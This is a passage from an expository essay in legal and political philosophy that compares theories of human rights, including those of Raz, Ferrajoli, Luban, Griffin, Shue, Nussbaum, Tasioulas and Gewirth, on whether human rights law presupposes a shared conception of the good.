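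Joseph Raz, an Israeli-born legal philosopher, connects human rights more closely to sovereignty, the authority of a state over its own affairs. A government that faces foreign criticism often replies that the matter is nobody else's business. For Raz, human rights are the rights whose violation invalidates that reply. *The Coherence of Human Rights' Foundations* (Riley, 2015) quotes a passage in which Raz says that human rights, like other rights, justify some measures against a violator but not all. For example, a state that censors newspapers may lose its grounds for objecting to a critical United Nations resolution but keep its grounds for objecting to an invasion.

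Raz justifies a human right in three stages, which a child's education can illustrate. First, the child's interest in being educated must be weighty enough to support a moral right. Second, there must be reason to hold the state responsible for protecting that interest. Third, international conditions must be such that the state cannot tell outsiders to stay away. If outside interference would nearly always be corrupt or make matters worse, the child could still have a moral right to education, but it might not be a human right in Raz's sense. His list of human rights can therefore change as international relations change.

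Raz called his essay *Human Rights Without Foundations*, but the first of these stages is a moral one. Ernst and Heilinger (2012) note in *The Philosophy of Human Rights* that he treats human rights as a subclass of moral rights. The title means that the whole list does not follow from some basic fact about being human, and that part of its justification depends on how states currently behave. On Raz's account, human rights law does not presuppose one complete conception of the good that everyone shares, but it does presuppose some truths about which interests matter, and he does not try to avoid this. The moral interests in the first stage of his argument are the same ones that Mahlmann calls goods.

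Other philosophers object to the whole approach. Riley argues that any account of human rights, even one that claims to do without foundations, needs a view of what those rights are and why they bind anyone. Ernst and Heilinger summarise several further criticisms. John Tasioulas objects that the political view makes human rights depend on institutional considerations that have nothing to do with their moral importance. Peter Schaber argues that the view fails by its own standard, because its supporters defend it as an accurate account of practice, which it is not.

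Schaber's complaint has some merit. A French prisoner who challenges his treatment in a French court relies on a human right even if no foreign government has heard of him. Raz could answer that his definition concerns what a violation would justify, not what any state is planning to do. That answer saves the definition, but it makes international action look less central to the prisoner's claim, since he wants the guards to stop beating him and probably does not care whether another state would be entitled to complain.

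Erasmus Mayr, whose work Ernst and Heilinger also describe, accepts a moderate version of the political view but argues that human rights do not depend on the existence of states. He thinks a convincing political theory even requires that human rights are mostly rights people have because they are human. If he is right, political and moral theories disagree less than they first appear to, and political theories are less able to separate human rights from claims about human beings.

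### Bobbio and Ferrajoli on enacted rights

In the essays collected as *The Age of Rights* (1990), the Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio claimed that the pressing problem is how to protect human rights, not how to justify them. He thought the search for one absolute foundation was hopeless, because the list of rights has changed throughout history and some rights conflict with others. The right not to be a slave, for example, abolishes the right to own slaves, which earlier legal systems had protected. He also thought that governments had largely settled the question of justification when they adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, because he saw general agreement as the only proof of a system of values that people can check.

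Bobbio thus replaces a philosophical proof with a historical fact. This avoids the presupposition in its justificatory sense, since the delegates could agree on the Declaration without agreeing on why its rights were sound. But he relies on the agreement itself, so his position is vulnerable in the causal sense if the agreement was weaker than he supposed. No state voted against the Declaration, but eight abstained, and most of Africa was still under colonial rule. Agreement also shows only that people accept a value. Governments once agreed that slavery was lawful, and Bobbio presumably did not think their agreement justified slavery.

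His practical point is stronger. A campaigner trying to free a political prisoner does not need to refute every sceptic about human rights first, and a better theory of dignity would probably not persuade the prison governor to release him. But protecting rights is harder to separate from justifying them when rights conflict. If a newspaper's freedom of expression threatens a defendant's right to a fair trial, a judge cannot fully protect both, and she has to know why each right matters to decide how much of it to protect.

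Luigi Ferrajoli, another Italian legal philosopher, separates the questions more carefully. He defines fundamental rights as those that legal norms give to everyone who has a certain status, such as being a person, a citizen or someone with the legal capacity to act. This definition is formal because it depends on who holds the right, not on what the right protects. The right to vote is fundamental because all adult citizens have it, whereas ownership of a particular house is not, because only the owner has it.

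Under this definition, if a constitution gave every person the right to a daily delivery of strawberry cake, Mahlmann's example of a trivial good, that right would be fundamental. Ferrajoli can accept this odd result because he separates three questions: what a fundamental right is, which fundamental rights a legal system contains, and which it ought to contain. Lawyers answer the second by reading the system's laws. The third belongs to political philosophy, where he offers his own criteria, including equality, democracy, peace and the protection of the weakest.

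Ferrajoli's definition does not presuppose a shared conception of the good in the justificatory sense, but only because it does not justify anything. Someone who thinks marriage is a sacrament and someone who thinks it is a tax arrangement can both use the definition to identify the fundamental rights in Italian law. When Ferrajoli says which rights a constitution should include, however, he appeals to the values of peace and equality. These do not amount to a full conception of the good, but some people reject them, including those who do not want peace on equal terms with people they consider heretics.

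Ferrajoli also argues that a constitution's purpose is to let people who differ, and perhaps distrust one another, live together in peace, and that such people need guaranteed rights more than people who share values do. This is his reply to critics of international constitutions, who often say that a constitution expresses the will or identity of a people and so cannot work without a shared culture. Suppose a country has two religious communities, one twice as large as the other. If they disagree about schools, marriage and worship, the smaller community needs a constitution to protect it from ordinary majority votes, which it would have little reason to fear if they agreed.

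This is a good argument that divided societies need enforceable rights, but it does not show that they can get them. The larger community has to accept limits on its power at the start and keep accepting them after it loses a case. Ferrajoli insists that the law should demand obedience, not belief, so members of the majority may still think the minority is wrong about God. But some of them, especially judges and police officers, must be willing to enforce the minority's rights. His account does not presuppose a shared conception of the good in the motivational sense as far as private convictions go, but it does require people to have some reason to comply. Whether the argument extends to a legal order for AI depends heavily on this point.

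Neither Italian philosopher can avoid the interpretive sense by appealing to validity. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that legal words have an "open texture", meaning they have both clear and doubtful cases. The ban on degrading treatment in the civil and political Covenant clearly covers a guard who makes prisoners crawl for their food. It is less clear whether it covers a life sentence with no chance of release. A judge can be certain that the ban is valid and still not know the answer. Ferrajoli proposes writing constitutions in more precise language so that judges have less to decide. This would help in some cases, but the drafters would then have to settle disagreements they could otherwise leave unresolved by using vague words.

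### Buchanan's reasons for having the system

The philosopher Allen Buchanan accepts that moral human rights may exist but rejects what he calls the "Mirroring View", that each legal right must correspond to one. *Human Rights Pragmatism and Human Dignity* (Luban, 2013) explains that, on this view, lawmakers should put into human rights law the moral rights that people have simply as human beings, and nothing else. Critics often say the right to periodic paid holidays in Article 24 of the Universal Declaration should have been left out, since it is hard to believe that human nature alone entitles anyone to paid holidays.

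Buchanan thinks lawmakers can have good reasons to create a legal right that does not mirror a moral one. In an example from his work on health, one person's interest in good health may be too small to justify making a whole society pay for hospitals and clean water, but the interests of millions of people together may justify it. Giving each of them a legal right may be the best way to ensure the government provides these things. Each person's legal right would then be justified without depending on a prior moral right of that person alone.

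He also has reasons for making the rights international. In Luban's summary, domestic protection often fails, and international rights give national courts and legislatures a text to adopt. They also give local activists something to cite against their own government, even when foreign governments do nothing. Buchanan also argues that a system of states needs human rights law to be legitimate. States claim wide powers over the people in their territory, and this claim is easier to defend if international law limits those powers.

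This means Buchanan doesn't have to find a conception of the good behind every right on the list, and to that extent he avoids presupposing one in the justificatory sense. But his reasons are all moral. Clean water matters because people suffer without it, and the legitimacy of states matters because people should not be subject to arbitrary power. In *The Heart of Human Rights* (2013), he says that the legal system as a whole should protect people's equal status and help them to have at least a minimally good life. Helping people to have such a life is close to Fenton's robust but limited conception of the good. Buchanan's view therefore still raises the question of whether human rights law presupposes a conception of the good, but about the legal system as a whole rather than each right.

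### Luban's pragmatist defence

David Luban, an American legal philosopher, agrees with Buchanan that legal rights need not mirror moral ones. He is a pragmatist, in the sense that he thinks theory should be fitted to practice and not the reverse. But he thinks Buchanan's original argument left a gap, because human rights could not function as law unless people also saw them as morally important.

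Luban begins with weak enforcement. The United States ratified the civil and political Covenant but declared that its main articles give nobody a claim in American courts without further legislation. It also declined to let the Human Rights Committee hear individual complaints against it. Americans therefore have rights under a binding treaty but no tribunal that can rule on a complaint about them. Luban accepts that a legal system can contain a few rights without remedies, but he thinks that if most of its rights lack them, it is a legal system in name only.

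In his view, the "mobilization of shame", a phrase he takes from human rights campaigners, fills the gap. Activists expose an abuse, the public becomes angry and the government retreats. This works only if people think the abuse is worse than a technical breach of the law. Governments break regulations on the size of shipping cartons, for example, without much embarrassment. Luban adds that nobody would found an organisation called Transnational Legal Claim Rights Watch.

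Ferrajoli would dispute the step from missing remedies to missing law, because he sees a missing remedy as a gap that lawmakers have a duty to fill, not as proof that the right does not exist. Luban's argument is also weaker in countries whose courts apply human rights treaties directly, and he acknowledges that the European Court of Human Rights has robust powers of enforcement. His argument is most persuasive for treaties backed by little more than reports and recommendations.

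Luban's evidence for the power of shame comes mainly from American conduct in war. In May 2013, the Obama administration announced that it preferred capturing suspects to killing them in drone strikes, and required "near certainty" that no civilians would be hurt, although it had long argued that human rights law did not apply on the battlefield. A former Pentagon official said that, early in the Iraq war, a strike expected to kill thirty or more civilians needed approval from the president or the defence secretary. Luban had heard officers say that the number later fell to ten, and eventually it approached zero. The law of war contains no fixed number, only a test of whether civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, so Luban infers that the limits reflected fear of public outrage.

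The inference is plausible but not secure. The government never confirmed the figures. Luban considers whether the threat of prosecution could explain the restraint instead and rightly thinks it unlikely, since the United States would not let a foreign court try its soldiers. But commanders may also have wanted fewer civilian deaths because each one helped the enemy recruit, and some may have thought it was wrong to kill civilians. The examples show that governments sometimes limit their conduct more than enforceable law requires, but not how much of this restraint is due to shame.

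Even if Luban is right about shame, he has shown only that human rights law depends on moral beliefs in the motivational sense. He himself says that people give these rights great weight because they think, "rightly or wrongly", that the rights are tied to something basic about humanity. A false belief could produce as much outrage as a true one. People could also share the outrage without sharing a conception of the good. The nun and the mountaineer may both be horrified by a photograph of a tortured prisoner.

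Luban then asks what people in human rights practice have in common, and he finds the answer in their treaties, which repeatedly mention dignity. He thinks its meaning comes from the rights in the treaties and from what courts and campaigners do with them, and he does not define it as reason, free will or the image of God. On this view, the Universal Declaration's right to paid holidays makes protection from endless work part of what dignity means. Luban notes that academics who mock this right may themselves be on paid sabbaticals.

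Given this order of explanation, using dignity to prove that the listed rights are the correct ones would be circular, as Luban recognises. He nevertheless calls dignity a "virtual" foundation, borrowing an image from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In a painting of a tower on a rock, the painted rock does not hold up the painted tower, but without it the picture would show a tower floating in the air. Similarly, human rights practice does not need a philosophical proof from dignity, but the people who take part in it are committed to two ideas that the word expresses, that every individual counts and that nobody should have to beg for their rights.

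These commitments are much less demanding than a religion. They mostly concern how people may treat one another, so they belong to the right more than to the good. Luban has a strong case that many conceptions of the good could accommodate them. But the commitments do more than describe practice. A society that ranks people by caste would reject the first, and a ruler who sees protection as a gift to loyal subjects would reject the second. Neither would have reason to adopt these ideas just because human rights lawyers share them.

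Luban's account of dignity also offers judges more help than validity alone. In 1977 the German Constitutional Court held that life imprisonment without parole violates human dignity, and in 1999 the Israeli Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about interrogating suspects in stress positions. Luban thinks a court's declaration that something violates dignity makes it so only if other courts, lawyers and campaigners accept the decision and use it, just as a ruling becomes part of the common law when later judges follow it.

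This explains how the word acquires a meaning over time. It is less useful to the first judge to decide, because nobody has yet had the chance to accept or ignore her ruling. She needs a reason to rule one way or the other. Luban reports that the German court's reason was that refusing any chance of parole presumes a criminal can never atone or develop as a person. People from many traditions might accept that reason, but it is a claim about what human beings are capable of and what it is wrong to deny them.

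## The view that a thin account of human needs or agency is enough

Some philosophers think human rights law needs claims about human beings like the one the German court made. They accept that the law presupposes something about what is good for people, but they think a thin account is enough and that almost anyone could accept it, whatever their religion. Unlike Maritain, they offer everyone the same reason for the rights. If they are correct, human rights law presupposes a conception of the good in the justificatory sense, but a fairly harmless one.

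### Griffin on personhood

The Oxford philosopher James Griffin, whose main work on the subject is *On Human Rights* (2008), starts by arguing, in a chapter for Ernst and Heilinger's collection, that people have too few agreed criteria for using the term "human right" correctly. Earlier writers derived natural rights from natural law, which they understood in Christian terms. When philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries dropped the theology, they put nothing in its place, so any group is now tempted to call its strongest concern a human right.

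Griffin responds that human rights protect personhood, or "normative agency", which is the ability to form a view of a worthwhile life and pursue it. This requires autonomy, which means choosing your own path without being controlled by others. It also requires minimum provision, which is enough education, information and resources to make a real choice and act on it, and liberty, which means that others do not forcibly stop you. A young woman who wants to become a nurse lacks autonomy if her father decides for her, minimum provision if she cannot read, and liberty if the police turn her away from the college.

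Griffin adds a further ground, "practicalities", because officials can rarely work out where to draw a line from normative agency alone. The line has to be simple enough for people to follow and should leave a safety margin. For example, a law might forbid the police to hit a detainee at all, even though one slap would not destroy her ability to run her life.

This account is thin because Griffin does not say which lives are worthwhile. He wants human rights to protect people's ability to choose a life, not to ensure that the life they choose goes well. But Tasioulas, in *On the Foundations of Human Rights* (2015), doubts that Griffin keeps to this. Critics have noticed that by agency Griffin sometimes seems to mean only the ability to act on one's intentions, which even a slave has, and sometimes a life with a range of valuable options, which requires someone to judge which options are valuable.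 Tasioulas suggests a charitable reading in which the bare ability qualifies a person for human rights, and the rights then protect its effective use. He also observes that Griffin defends a right to same-sex marriage by appealing to the value of deep personal relations and accomplishment, goods that go beyond agency.

Tasioulas also objects that Griffin justifies some rights in a roundabout way. On Griffin's account, torture violates a human right because it leaves the victim unable to decide for himself or to stick to his decision. That describes many interrogations well, but most people would say the pain itself is a large part of why torture violates a right. A guard who tortures a prisoner for amusement, wanting nothing from him, seems to violate the right just as directly.

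### Shue on basic rights

In *Basic Rights* (1980), the American philosopher Henry Shue asked what people need in order to enjoy any right at all. In his view, a right gives someone a justified demand that society guarantee her enjoyment of something against standard threats. He argued that everyone has a right to something, that some other things are necessary for enjoying it as a right, whatever it is, and that everyone therefore has a right to those things too.

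Shue's chapter *Security and Subsistence* counts physical security as a basic right, which it describes as a right not to suffer murder, torture, mayhem, rape or assault. If a woman has a legal right to attend political meetings, but a gang beats women who go and the police do nothing, she does not enjoy that right, because anyone can keep her at home with a threat. The same reasoning applies to subsistence, which includes clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and basic preventive health care. If she is starving, she cannot go to the meeting, and if one landlord controls all the food, he can make her stay away. Shue also counts some liberties as basic, including political participation. Without them, even people whom a dictator feeds well have no guarantee of food, because they cannot resist if he stops.

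Shue doesn't have to rank goods to give security priority. He accepts that education may be richer and more distinctively human than going through life without being assaulted. He puts security first only because people cannot enjoy their other rights without it. A nun who cares most about the right to worship and a mountaineer who cares most about the right to travel therefore have the same reason to support a right to security. They only have to agree that people have at least one right, and a government that has ratified a human rights treaty can hardly deny that.

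Yonehara's *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?* discusses a counterexample to Shue's argument from the German philosopher Thomas Pogge. Kidnappers beat and starve a man, so he has neither security nor subsistence, but he still enjoys his right not to be arbitrarily deprived of his nationality. Yonehara replies that the man enjoys his nationality but does not enjoy it *as a right*. This fits Shue's definition, since the man could not resist if someone tried to take his nationality away. But the reply makes Shue's conclusion depend heavily on a strict definition of enjoying a right. Security also comes in degrees. People vote in cities where some assaults go unpunished, and it would be odd to say that none of them enjoys the right to vote. Shue's argument therefore best supports a right to some minimum of security and food, but a judge could not use it to determine exactly where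 that minimum lies.

### Nussbaum on capabilities

Martha Nussbaum, the American philosopher whose list Fenton borrowed, asks what each person is actually able to do and to be. Her list has ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason, which includes forming a conception of the good; affiliation with other people; living with concern for animals and nature; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings. She holds that a just society must bring every citizen up to a threshold in all ten. It cannot make up for a shortage of one by providing more of another, so good hospitals do not compensate for having no elections.

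Nussbaum's list of capabilities is long for a thin account, but she separates having a capability from using it. A fasting man and a starving man both go without food, but only the first could eat if he wanted to. The government's job is to make food available, not to make anyone eat it. A monk can therefore support the list even though he has given up property, sex and most kinds of play.

Nussbaum changed her mind about how to justify the list. In the early 1990s she drew on Aristotle and called her view a "thick vague" theory of the good. By *Women and Human Development* (2000) she had adopted Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, and presented the list as a partial, political conception that citizens could accept without accepting Aristotle. She also kept the wording general so that countries could apply it differently. She thinks Germany may ban antisemitic speech because of its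 history, while the United States may protect it. The general wording makes the list easier to accept, but judges in either country cannot tell from the list alone how far freedom of speech extends.

### Tasioulas on interests and dignity

Tasioulas thinks it is a mistake to look for a very small set of goods. In his view, any universal human interest can support a human right, and his examples include health, physical security, autonomy, understanding, friendship, achievement and play. He limits the list of rights at a later stage, by asking which interests can impose duties on other people.

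He combines these interests with equal human dignity. In his view, all human beings have the same basic moral status because they belong to a species with characteristic features such as a limited lifespan, memory, language and the ability to act on reasons. His position is close to that of natural law theorists such as John Finnis, although he separates dignity from rights more sharply than they do.

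To decide whether people have a human right to something, Tasioulas asks whether having it would serve a basic interest of every human being in a given historical period. He then asks whether that interest is important enough, in each person's case, to justify duties on others. Finally, he asks whether those duties would be feasible, given the burden they would place on other people and other values. There is a human right only if all three answers are yes. Because the answers depend on the period, the list of human rights can change. For example, people may now have a right to fertility treatment, which nobody could have had before doctors developed the treatment.

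Tasioulas applies these tests to "the highest attainable standard" of health, a phrase from the economic and social Covenant. If governments had to make everyone as healthy as possible, they would have to keep overriding people's choices about food, work and leisure, which would damage their interest in autonomy. Providing only the best attainable health *care* would probably cost so much that too little would be left for other rights. He concludes that the human right is considerably less demanding.

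Equal dignity also limits what can count as a cost or a benefit. Forcing healthy people to give up their organs might save more lives than it ended, but Tasioulas rejects a right to other people's organs because human beings are not just places where interests are located. Similarly, a parent's outrage at having a gay teacher in the school does not count against the teacher's right to non-discrimination, because it rests on a denial of his equal worth. If such parents were ready to bring down the whole education system, Tasioulas thinks the government might be justified in not enforcing the right strictly, but it would then owe the teacher an apology and reparation.

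Griffin objects to accounts like this on practical grounds. He asks where the list of interests ends, and how much of each interest is a matter of human rights. He wants a definition that lawyers, officials and campaigners will adopt and will not muddle over time, and he doubts that a long list of interests can provide one. Tasioulas replies that Griffin has the same problem. An extremely expensive operation may be the only way to keep someone alive as an agent, but it does not follow that she has a human right to it, so Griffin also has to decide when a good imposes duties. This reply is fair, because starting with fewer goods reduces the number of such decisions but does not make any of them easier.

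Mahlmann raises a problem for all accounts based on interests. One person's interest in speaking freely, however important, does not by itself explain why anyone else has a duty to let her speak. In his view, only a normative principle, such as a principle of justice, can do that. Tasioulas has part of an answer, because on his account the interests always belong to beings of equal worth. But he doubts that philosophers can say much in general about when an interest creates a duty.

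### Gewirth's argument from action

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to find the missing principle in the fact that people act. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he aimed to convince even someone who denies having any moral obligations. Capps and Pattinson, in *The Past, Present and Future of Ethical Rationalism*, set out his argument in the version developed by the British legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld. Each person has to go through it in the first person, and in a slightly shortened form it runs as follows:

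1. I act for a purpose that I have freely chosen.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good, in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
3. I need certain things in order to act for any purpose, or to act successfully. My life is one of them, and freedom is another.
4. These things are good for me whatever my purposes are, so I ought to defend them unless I am willing to accept damage to my ability to act.
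5. Other agents therefore ought not to take them from me against my will, and ought to help me if I cannot secure them myself. In other words, I have a right to them.
6. I have this right simply because I am an agent.
7. Every other agent therefore has the same right.

Gewirth defends the sixth step by supposing that someone denies it. A duke might say he has the right because he is a duke. He would then have to accept that losing his title would mean losing the right. But the first five steps apply to him as an agent, with or without a title, so he would be denying something he has already accepted. The seventh step follows from consistency, because if being an agent is enough to give me the right, it is enough for anyone.

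Gewirth uses "good" in a very weak sense in this argument. Both a burglar and a nurse regard what they do as good in this sense, so people don't have to agree about which purposes are worthwhile. Gewirth can still rank rights by how much people need the things those rights protect in order to act. What people need to act at all, such as life, comes first, followed by what they need to maintain their current level of success, and then by what would increase it. People have a duty to help others only if those others cannot manage alone and helping would not require the helpers to give up something they need just as much.

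The standard objection concerns the move from the fourth step to the fifth. My need for freedom gives me a reason to defend it, but it does not obviously give anyone else a reason to respect it, or require me to think that it does. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that claiming a right is different from claiming to need something, and makes sense only where people have socially established rules. Two castaways fighting over one life jacket can each think that she must keep it without thinking that the other does wrong by grabbing it. An egoist could see all of life this way and so never reach the fifth step.

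Gewirth and Beyleveld answer that the "ought" in the fifth step is a demand the agent must make from her own standpoint, not yet a moral one. They argue that if she accepted that others may take away her freedom, she would be accepting that she may lose it, which contradicts the fourth step. But a castaway can accept that her rival breaks no rule and still hold on to the life jacket with all her strength, without consenting to lose it. The critics' argument therefore seems stronger on this point.

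Beyleveld has since added that what an agent must accept to understand her own agency binds agents collectively as well as individually. The castaway would then have to treat her rival's need for the life jacket as a reason, along with her own. This would close the gap, but an egoist will deny that understanding himself as an agent commits him to treating other people's needs as reasons.

Beyleveld also has a fallback argument, which keeps the first four steps and assumes that other people deserve equal concern and respect. This version cannot convince an egoist. But Capps and Pattinson say that all human rights instruments make or imply the same assumption, so it is probably enough for a theory of human rights law. Because the assumption is a claim about the right, this version comes close to justifying human rights without a shared conception of the good, provided that people accept that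 others count equally.

### Forst's right to justification

Rainer Forst, a German political philosopher, starts directly from equal respect. In *The Right to Justification* (published in English in 2012), he argues that every person has a basic moral right to adequate reasons for the rules and actions that affect her in relevant ways. These reasons must be reciprocal, so nobody may claim what he denies to others or assume that they share his values or religion. They must also be general, so they have to take everyone affected into account, not only the powerful. In his view, human rights are claims that nobody can reject with reasons of this kind. They include political rights, because people must be able to demand reasons and not just hope for good treatment.

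Forst's theory can decide the missionary case, which was difficult for theories based on overlapping consensus. Suppose a government bans a missionary from preaching on the grounds that conversion endangers people's souls. His listeners may not share that belief, so it is not a reciprocal reason for controlling what they hear. Forst can therefore reject the ban without claiming that choosing one's religion is part of a good life.

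A devout official could reply that Forst has ruled out the official's most important reason in advance because Forst values personal autonomy. Mahlmann similarly thinks that theories which reject any list of human goods out of respect for human diversity and autonomy presuppose one such good, the liberty to determine one's own life. Forst could answer that his principle concerns a person's status, so the state owes her reasons even if she does not want to direct her own life and would be happier doing as she is told.

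That answer is coherent, but it works better for the principle than for its application. A government owes more justification for closing a church than for repainting a bus stop. To tell the two apart, officials need some idea of which burdens matter to people, and that idea is a modest claim about the good.

### Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

Griffin's account gives no human rights to babies, although an account that almost anyone could accept presumably would. He proposes that only normative agents have human rights, with "no exceptions" for infants, people with serious mental disabilities or people in a permanent vegetative state. He thinks we have weighty moral obligations to all of them, but of another kind. He argues, again on practical grounds, that if lawyers allowed a few exceptions, campaigners would press for more, and the term "human right" would become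 vague once more. He concedes that an account that included infants could explain human rights adequately, and objects only that it would be less clear.

Tasioulas finds this implication unacceptable, since most people are firmly convinced that torturing a baby violates the baby's human rights. Griffin's proposal also fits badly with existing law. Almost every state has ratified the UN's *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989), which protects children from birth, and the *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2006) covers people with severe intellectual impairments. Griffin's definition is meant to win wide acceptance among lawyers, but accepting it would require many of them to say that these treaties misuse the term "human rights".

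Gewirth's argument has the same difficulty, because it also gives rights to agents. He proposed that young children and others who are only partly agents have rights in proportion to their abilities. Capps and Pattinson reject this because the rights in his argument are waivable, and only an agent can waive a right. Beyleveld and Pattinson instead argue from precaution. They say we have duties to protect a being who seems not to be an agent, because we cannot be certain that it isn't one and the mistake would be serious. This covers infants, and might eventually cover some AI systems, but it gives a strange explanation of why nobody may hurt a baby. Most parents would say it is wrong because of what happens to the baby, not because she might be an agent.

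Nussbaum wants the same ten capabilities for citizens with severe cognitive disabilities as for everyone else. She thinks that if someone cannot exercise one of them, a guardian should do so for her, including by voting on her behalf. Tasioulas can appeal directly to a baby's interest in avoiding pain. On his account, a newborn or a person with advanced dementia also has the same dignity as a scientific genius, because all belong to the human species.

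But this solution reopens a dispute that the agency accounts avoid. If belonging to the species is enough for equal status, an opponent of abortion will say that a foetus has it too. Griffin can answer that a foetus is not a normative agent, but neither is a newborn. Including newborns but not foetuses requires a further claim about when a human being gains equal status, and people do not agree on one.

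### A believer who puts obedience first

A woman might believe that a good life consists in obeying God, and that wanting to choose one's own path is a temptation to resist. Griffin can tell her that she has used her normative agency to choose obedience, and that human rights protect her choice. But she may not recognise herself in this description, because in her view she obeyed God's command and did not select her religion from a range of options.

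David Miller thinks this problem arises from Griffin's narrowly liberal understanding of human agency, which he criticises in *Personhood versus Human Needs as Grounds for Human Rights*. Miller starts instead from activities that recur across societies, and asks what people need in order to take part in them at a minimally decent level. Simon Hope, whose work Ernst and Heilinger summarise, similarly doubts that appeals to personhood give intelligible reasons to people with very different ways of life. He would appeal instead to the vulnerabilities that all human beings share. The believer can accept this appeal without difficulty, because she can starve or bleed to death like anyone else.

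She may even prefer the narrower religious freedom that results. Tasioulas points out that, on Miller's account, people need protection from being forced to live by values they cannot endorse, but that need does not give them a right to seek converts or establish a church. The missionary would therefore lose the protection that Griffin's right to liberty seems to offer him.

Nussbaum can reassure a religious believer that nobody will make her use capabilities she does not want. But if the believer's daughter must grow up able to form her own conception of the good, the girl will need an education that prepares her for lives her mother considers sinful, so the mother objects to her daughter having this capability at all, whether or not she uses it.

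Tasioulas relies less on autonomy, which he treats as only one interest among several. He thinks that even an arranged marriage the couple cannot leave may contain real friendship, though he doubts that forced worship does the worshipper any good. But he holds that people have these interests whether or not they believe they do. If the mother denies that her daughter has an interest in autonomy, he will say she is mistaken. He may be right, but he is then defending his account because it is true, not because almost everyone could accept it.

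### The trade-off between agreement and guidance

The accounts that win the most agreement tend to settle the fewest cases. Shue starts only from the premise that someone has a right to something. This lets him condemn beatings and starvation, but it helps little with disputes about blasphemy or inheritance. A theory of needs covers more, but Tasioulas asks how the idea of a decent life alone can show that such a life requires freedom of movement but not a vote. People who agree that it requires education may still disagree about whether this means primary school or university.

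Griffin's account, which rests on autonomy, answers more of these questions, but a believer who values obedience over autonomy would not accept it. The longer lists of goods from Nussbaum and Tasioulas can support most of the rights in the Universal Declaration. However, they include goods such as play and achievement, and people who agree that these are goods may still doubt that a government has any duty to provide them. Even with a longer list, Tasioulas expects that moral reasoning will sometimes leave the content of a right indeterminate, and laws or social conventions will have to complete it.

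Gewirth's ranking by need seems to offer guidance from very thin assumptions, and a dispute over a blood transfusion shows how far that guidance goes. A Jehovah's Witness can refuse blood for herself, because she can waive her own right to life-saving treatment. If she refuses it for her three-year-old son, a judge has to decide. Gewirth's ranking gives the child's life priority, since he needs it for any purpose he may ever have, and most judges would order the transfusion. But his mother believes that accepting blood is a grave sin, and that her son's relationship with God matters more than how long he lives. The ranking gives her no reason to change her mind, because it is based only on what people need in order to act.

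## The views that a full account of the good is needed or always at work

Two groups of writers deny that lawyers can justify and apply human rights without relying on some wider view of human nature and value, but they draw opposite conclusions. Natural lawyers and many religious thinkers say that human rights need a full and true account of the good, and they offer one. Critics such as Martti Koskenniemi and Makau Mutua say that every application of a right already favours somebody's view of the good, and that lawyers who claim to be neutral conceal this.

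### Natural law in Maritain and Finnis

Natural law theorists hold that reason can discover how people ought to live by asking what is good for beings like them. Maritain took his version from Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, and used it to defend human rights. He believed that everyone has some knowledge of what people owe one another, even without studying philosophy, so he was not troubled that supporters of human rights disagreed about the reasons for them. If all human beings share one nature, a Marxist and a Catholic can both recognise that slavery is wrong, although Maritain would say that only the Catholic can fully explain why. He thought human rights law presupposes a thick account in the justificatory sense, but he did not expect governments to accept that account before they signed.

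John Finnis, an Australian legal philosopher who taught at Oxford, gave a more exact version in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, religion and practical reasonableness, which means ordering one's own life intelligently. He thinks anyone who reflects on these goods will see that they are worth having, much as anyone can see that it is better to know something than to be wrong about it. He does not infer them from biology or God's commands.

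Finnis's list resembles Tasioulas's, but his account is thicker because he adds rules to the list. He holds that none of the goods is more basic than the others, so nobody can convert them into a common unit and add up the results. He also holds that nobody may deliberately damage a basic good in one person for the sake of some further benefit. This rule makes some rights absolute, so a government may not, for example, kill one innocent person to save ten. But the same rule forbids a doctor to give a lethal dose to a patient who asks for it, since she would be choosing to destroy the good of life. Someone could accept all seven goods and still reject this rule because she thinks a patient in agony may reasonably decide that his life is no longer good for him.

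Wright (2010), in *The Disintegration of the Idea of Human Rights*, doubts that Finnis can do without God. He thinks the argument is plausible only with religious premises, and that many people will reject it with them. The problem is easiest to see with absolute rules. Discussing a similar argument by MacIntyre, Wright suggests that a believer could trust divine providence to ensure that keeping such a rule never does more harm than good over eternity. An atheist will want some other reason to let ten people die rather than kill one.

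### Perry and Wolterstorff on whether rights need God

The American legal scholar Michael Perry opened *The Idea of Human Rights* (1998) with two quotations, which Providence's *From Where Do Human Rights Come?* (2025) reproduces. The historian R. H. Tawney wrote that nobody can believe that every human being is infinitely important without believing in God. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that almost everyone accepts that human life is sacred, some out of religious faith and others out of "secular but deep philosophical belief". Perry's view is closer to Tawney's. According to *The Morality of Human Rights* (2015), he holds that nobody has yet given a plausible nonreligious foundation for human rights, so the idea appears unavoidably religious.

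Perry is asking whether an atheist has a good reason to think that every human being is worth protecting, including those who are cruel or of no use to anyone. This is easy to mistake for a claim about how atheists behave, but an atheist can oppose torture as firmly as any Christian whether or not she has such a reason. Koppelman (2007), in *Religion and human rights*, reported a long argument among bloggers about Perry's view, in which Perry protested that people had misunderstood him.

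Some believers go further and regard concepts such as dignity as religious ideas expressed in secular terms, a view that the National Humanities Center's *The Sacred and the Humane* (2011) sets out. This risks making the claim that human rights need religion true by definition. If any belief strong enough to protect everyone counts as religious, an atheist can accept the claim without believing in God.

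Perry may also have made the secular philosopher's task harder than the law requires. He says every human being has inherent dignity and is therefore inviolable. The legal scholar Morgan Cloud, in *Human Rights for the Real World*, answers that the Universal Declaration and the two Covenants affirm this dignity but never infer inviolability from it. Every modern state imprisons criminals and some execute them, and international law accepts this if the courts act justly. Cloud thinks secular philosophy can easily support such a standard.

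He is right about prison, but his other example is weaker. He supposes that the police have caught a man who may know where terrorists have hidden a nuclear bomb, and he expects many supporters of human rights to accept torturing the man. Perhaps they would, but the legal right not to be tortured is absolute. A rule that protects even a mass murderer from torture is close to what Perry means by inviolability.

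The American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff argues that a right is a claim to the good of being treated in a certain way, and that people have such a right when any other treatment would fail to respect their worth. A person needs only to be human to have a human right, so his argument requires some feature that gives every human being worth, and more worth than any animal has.

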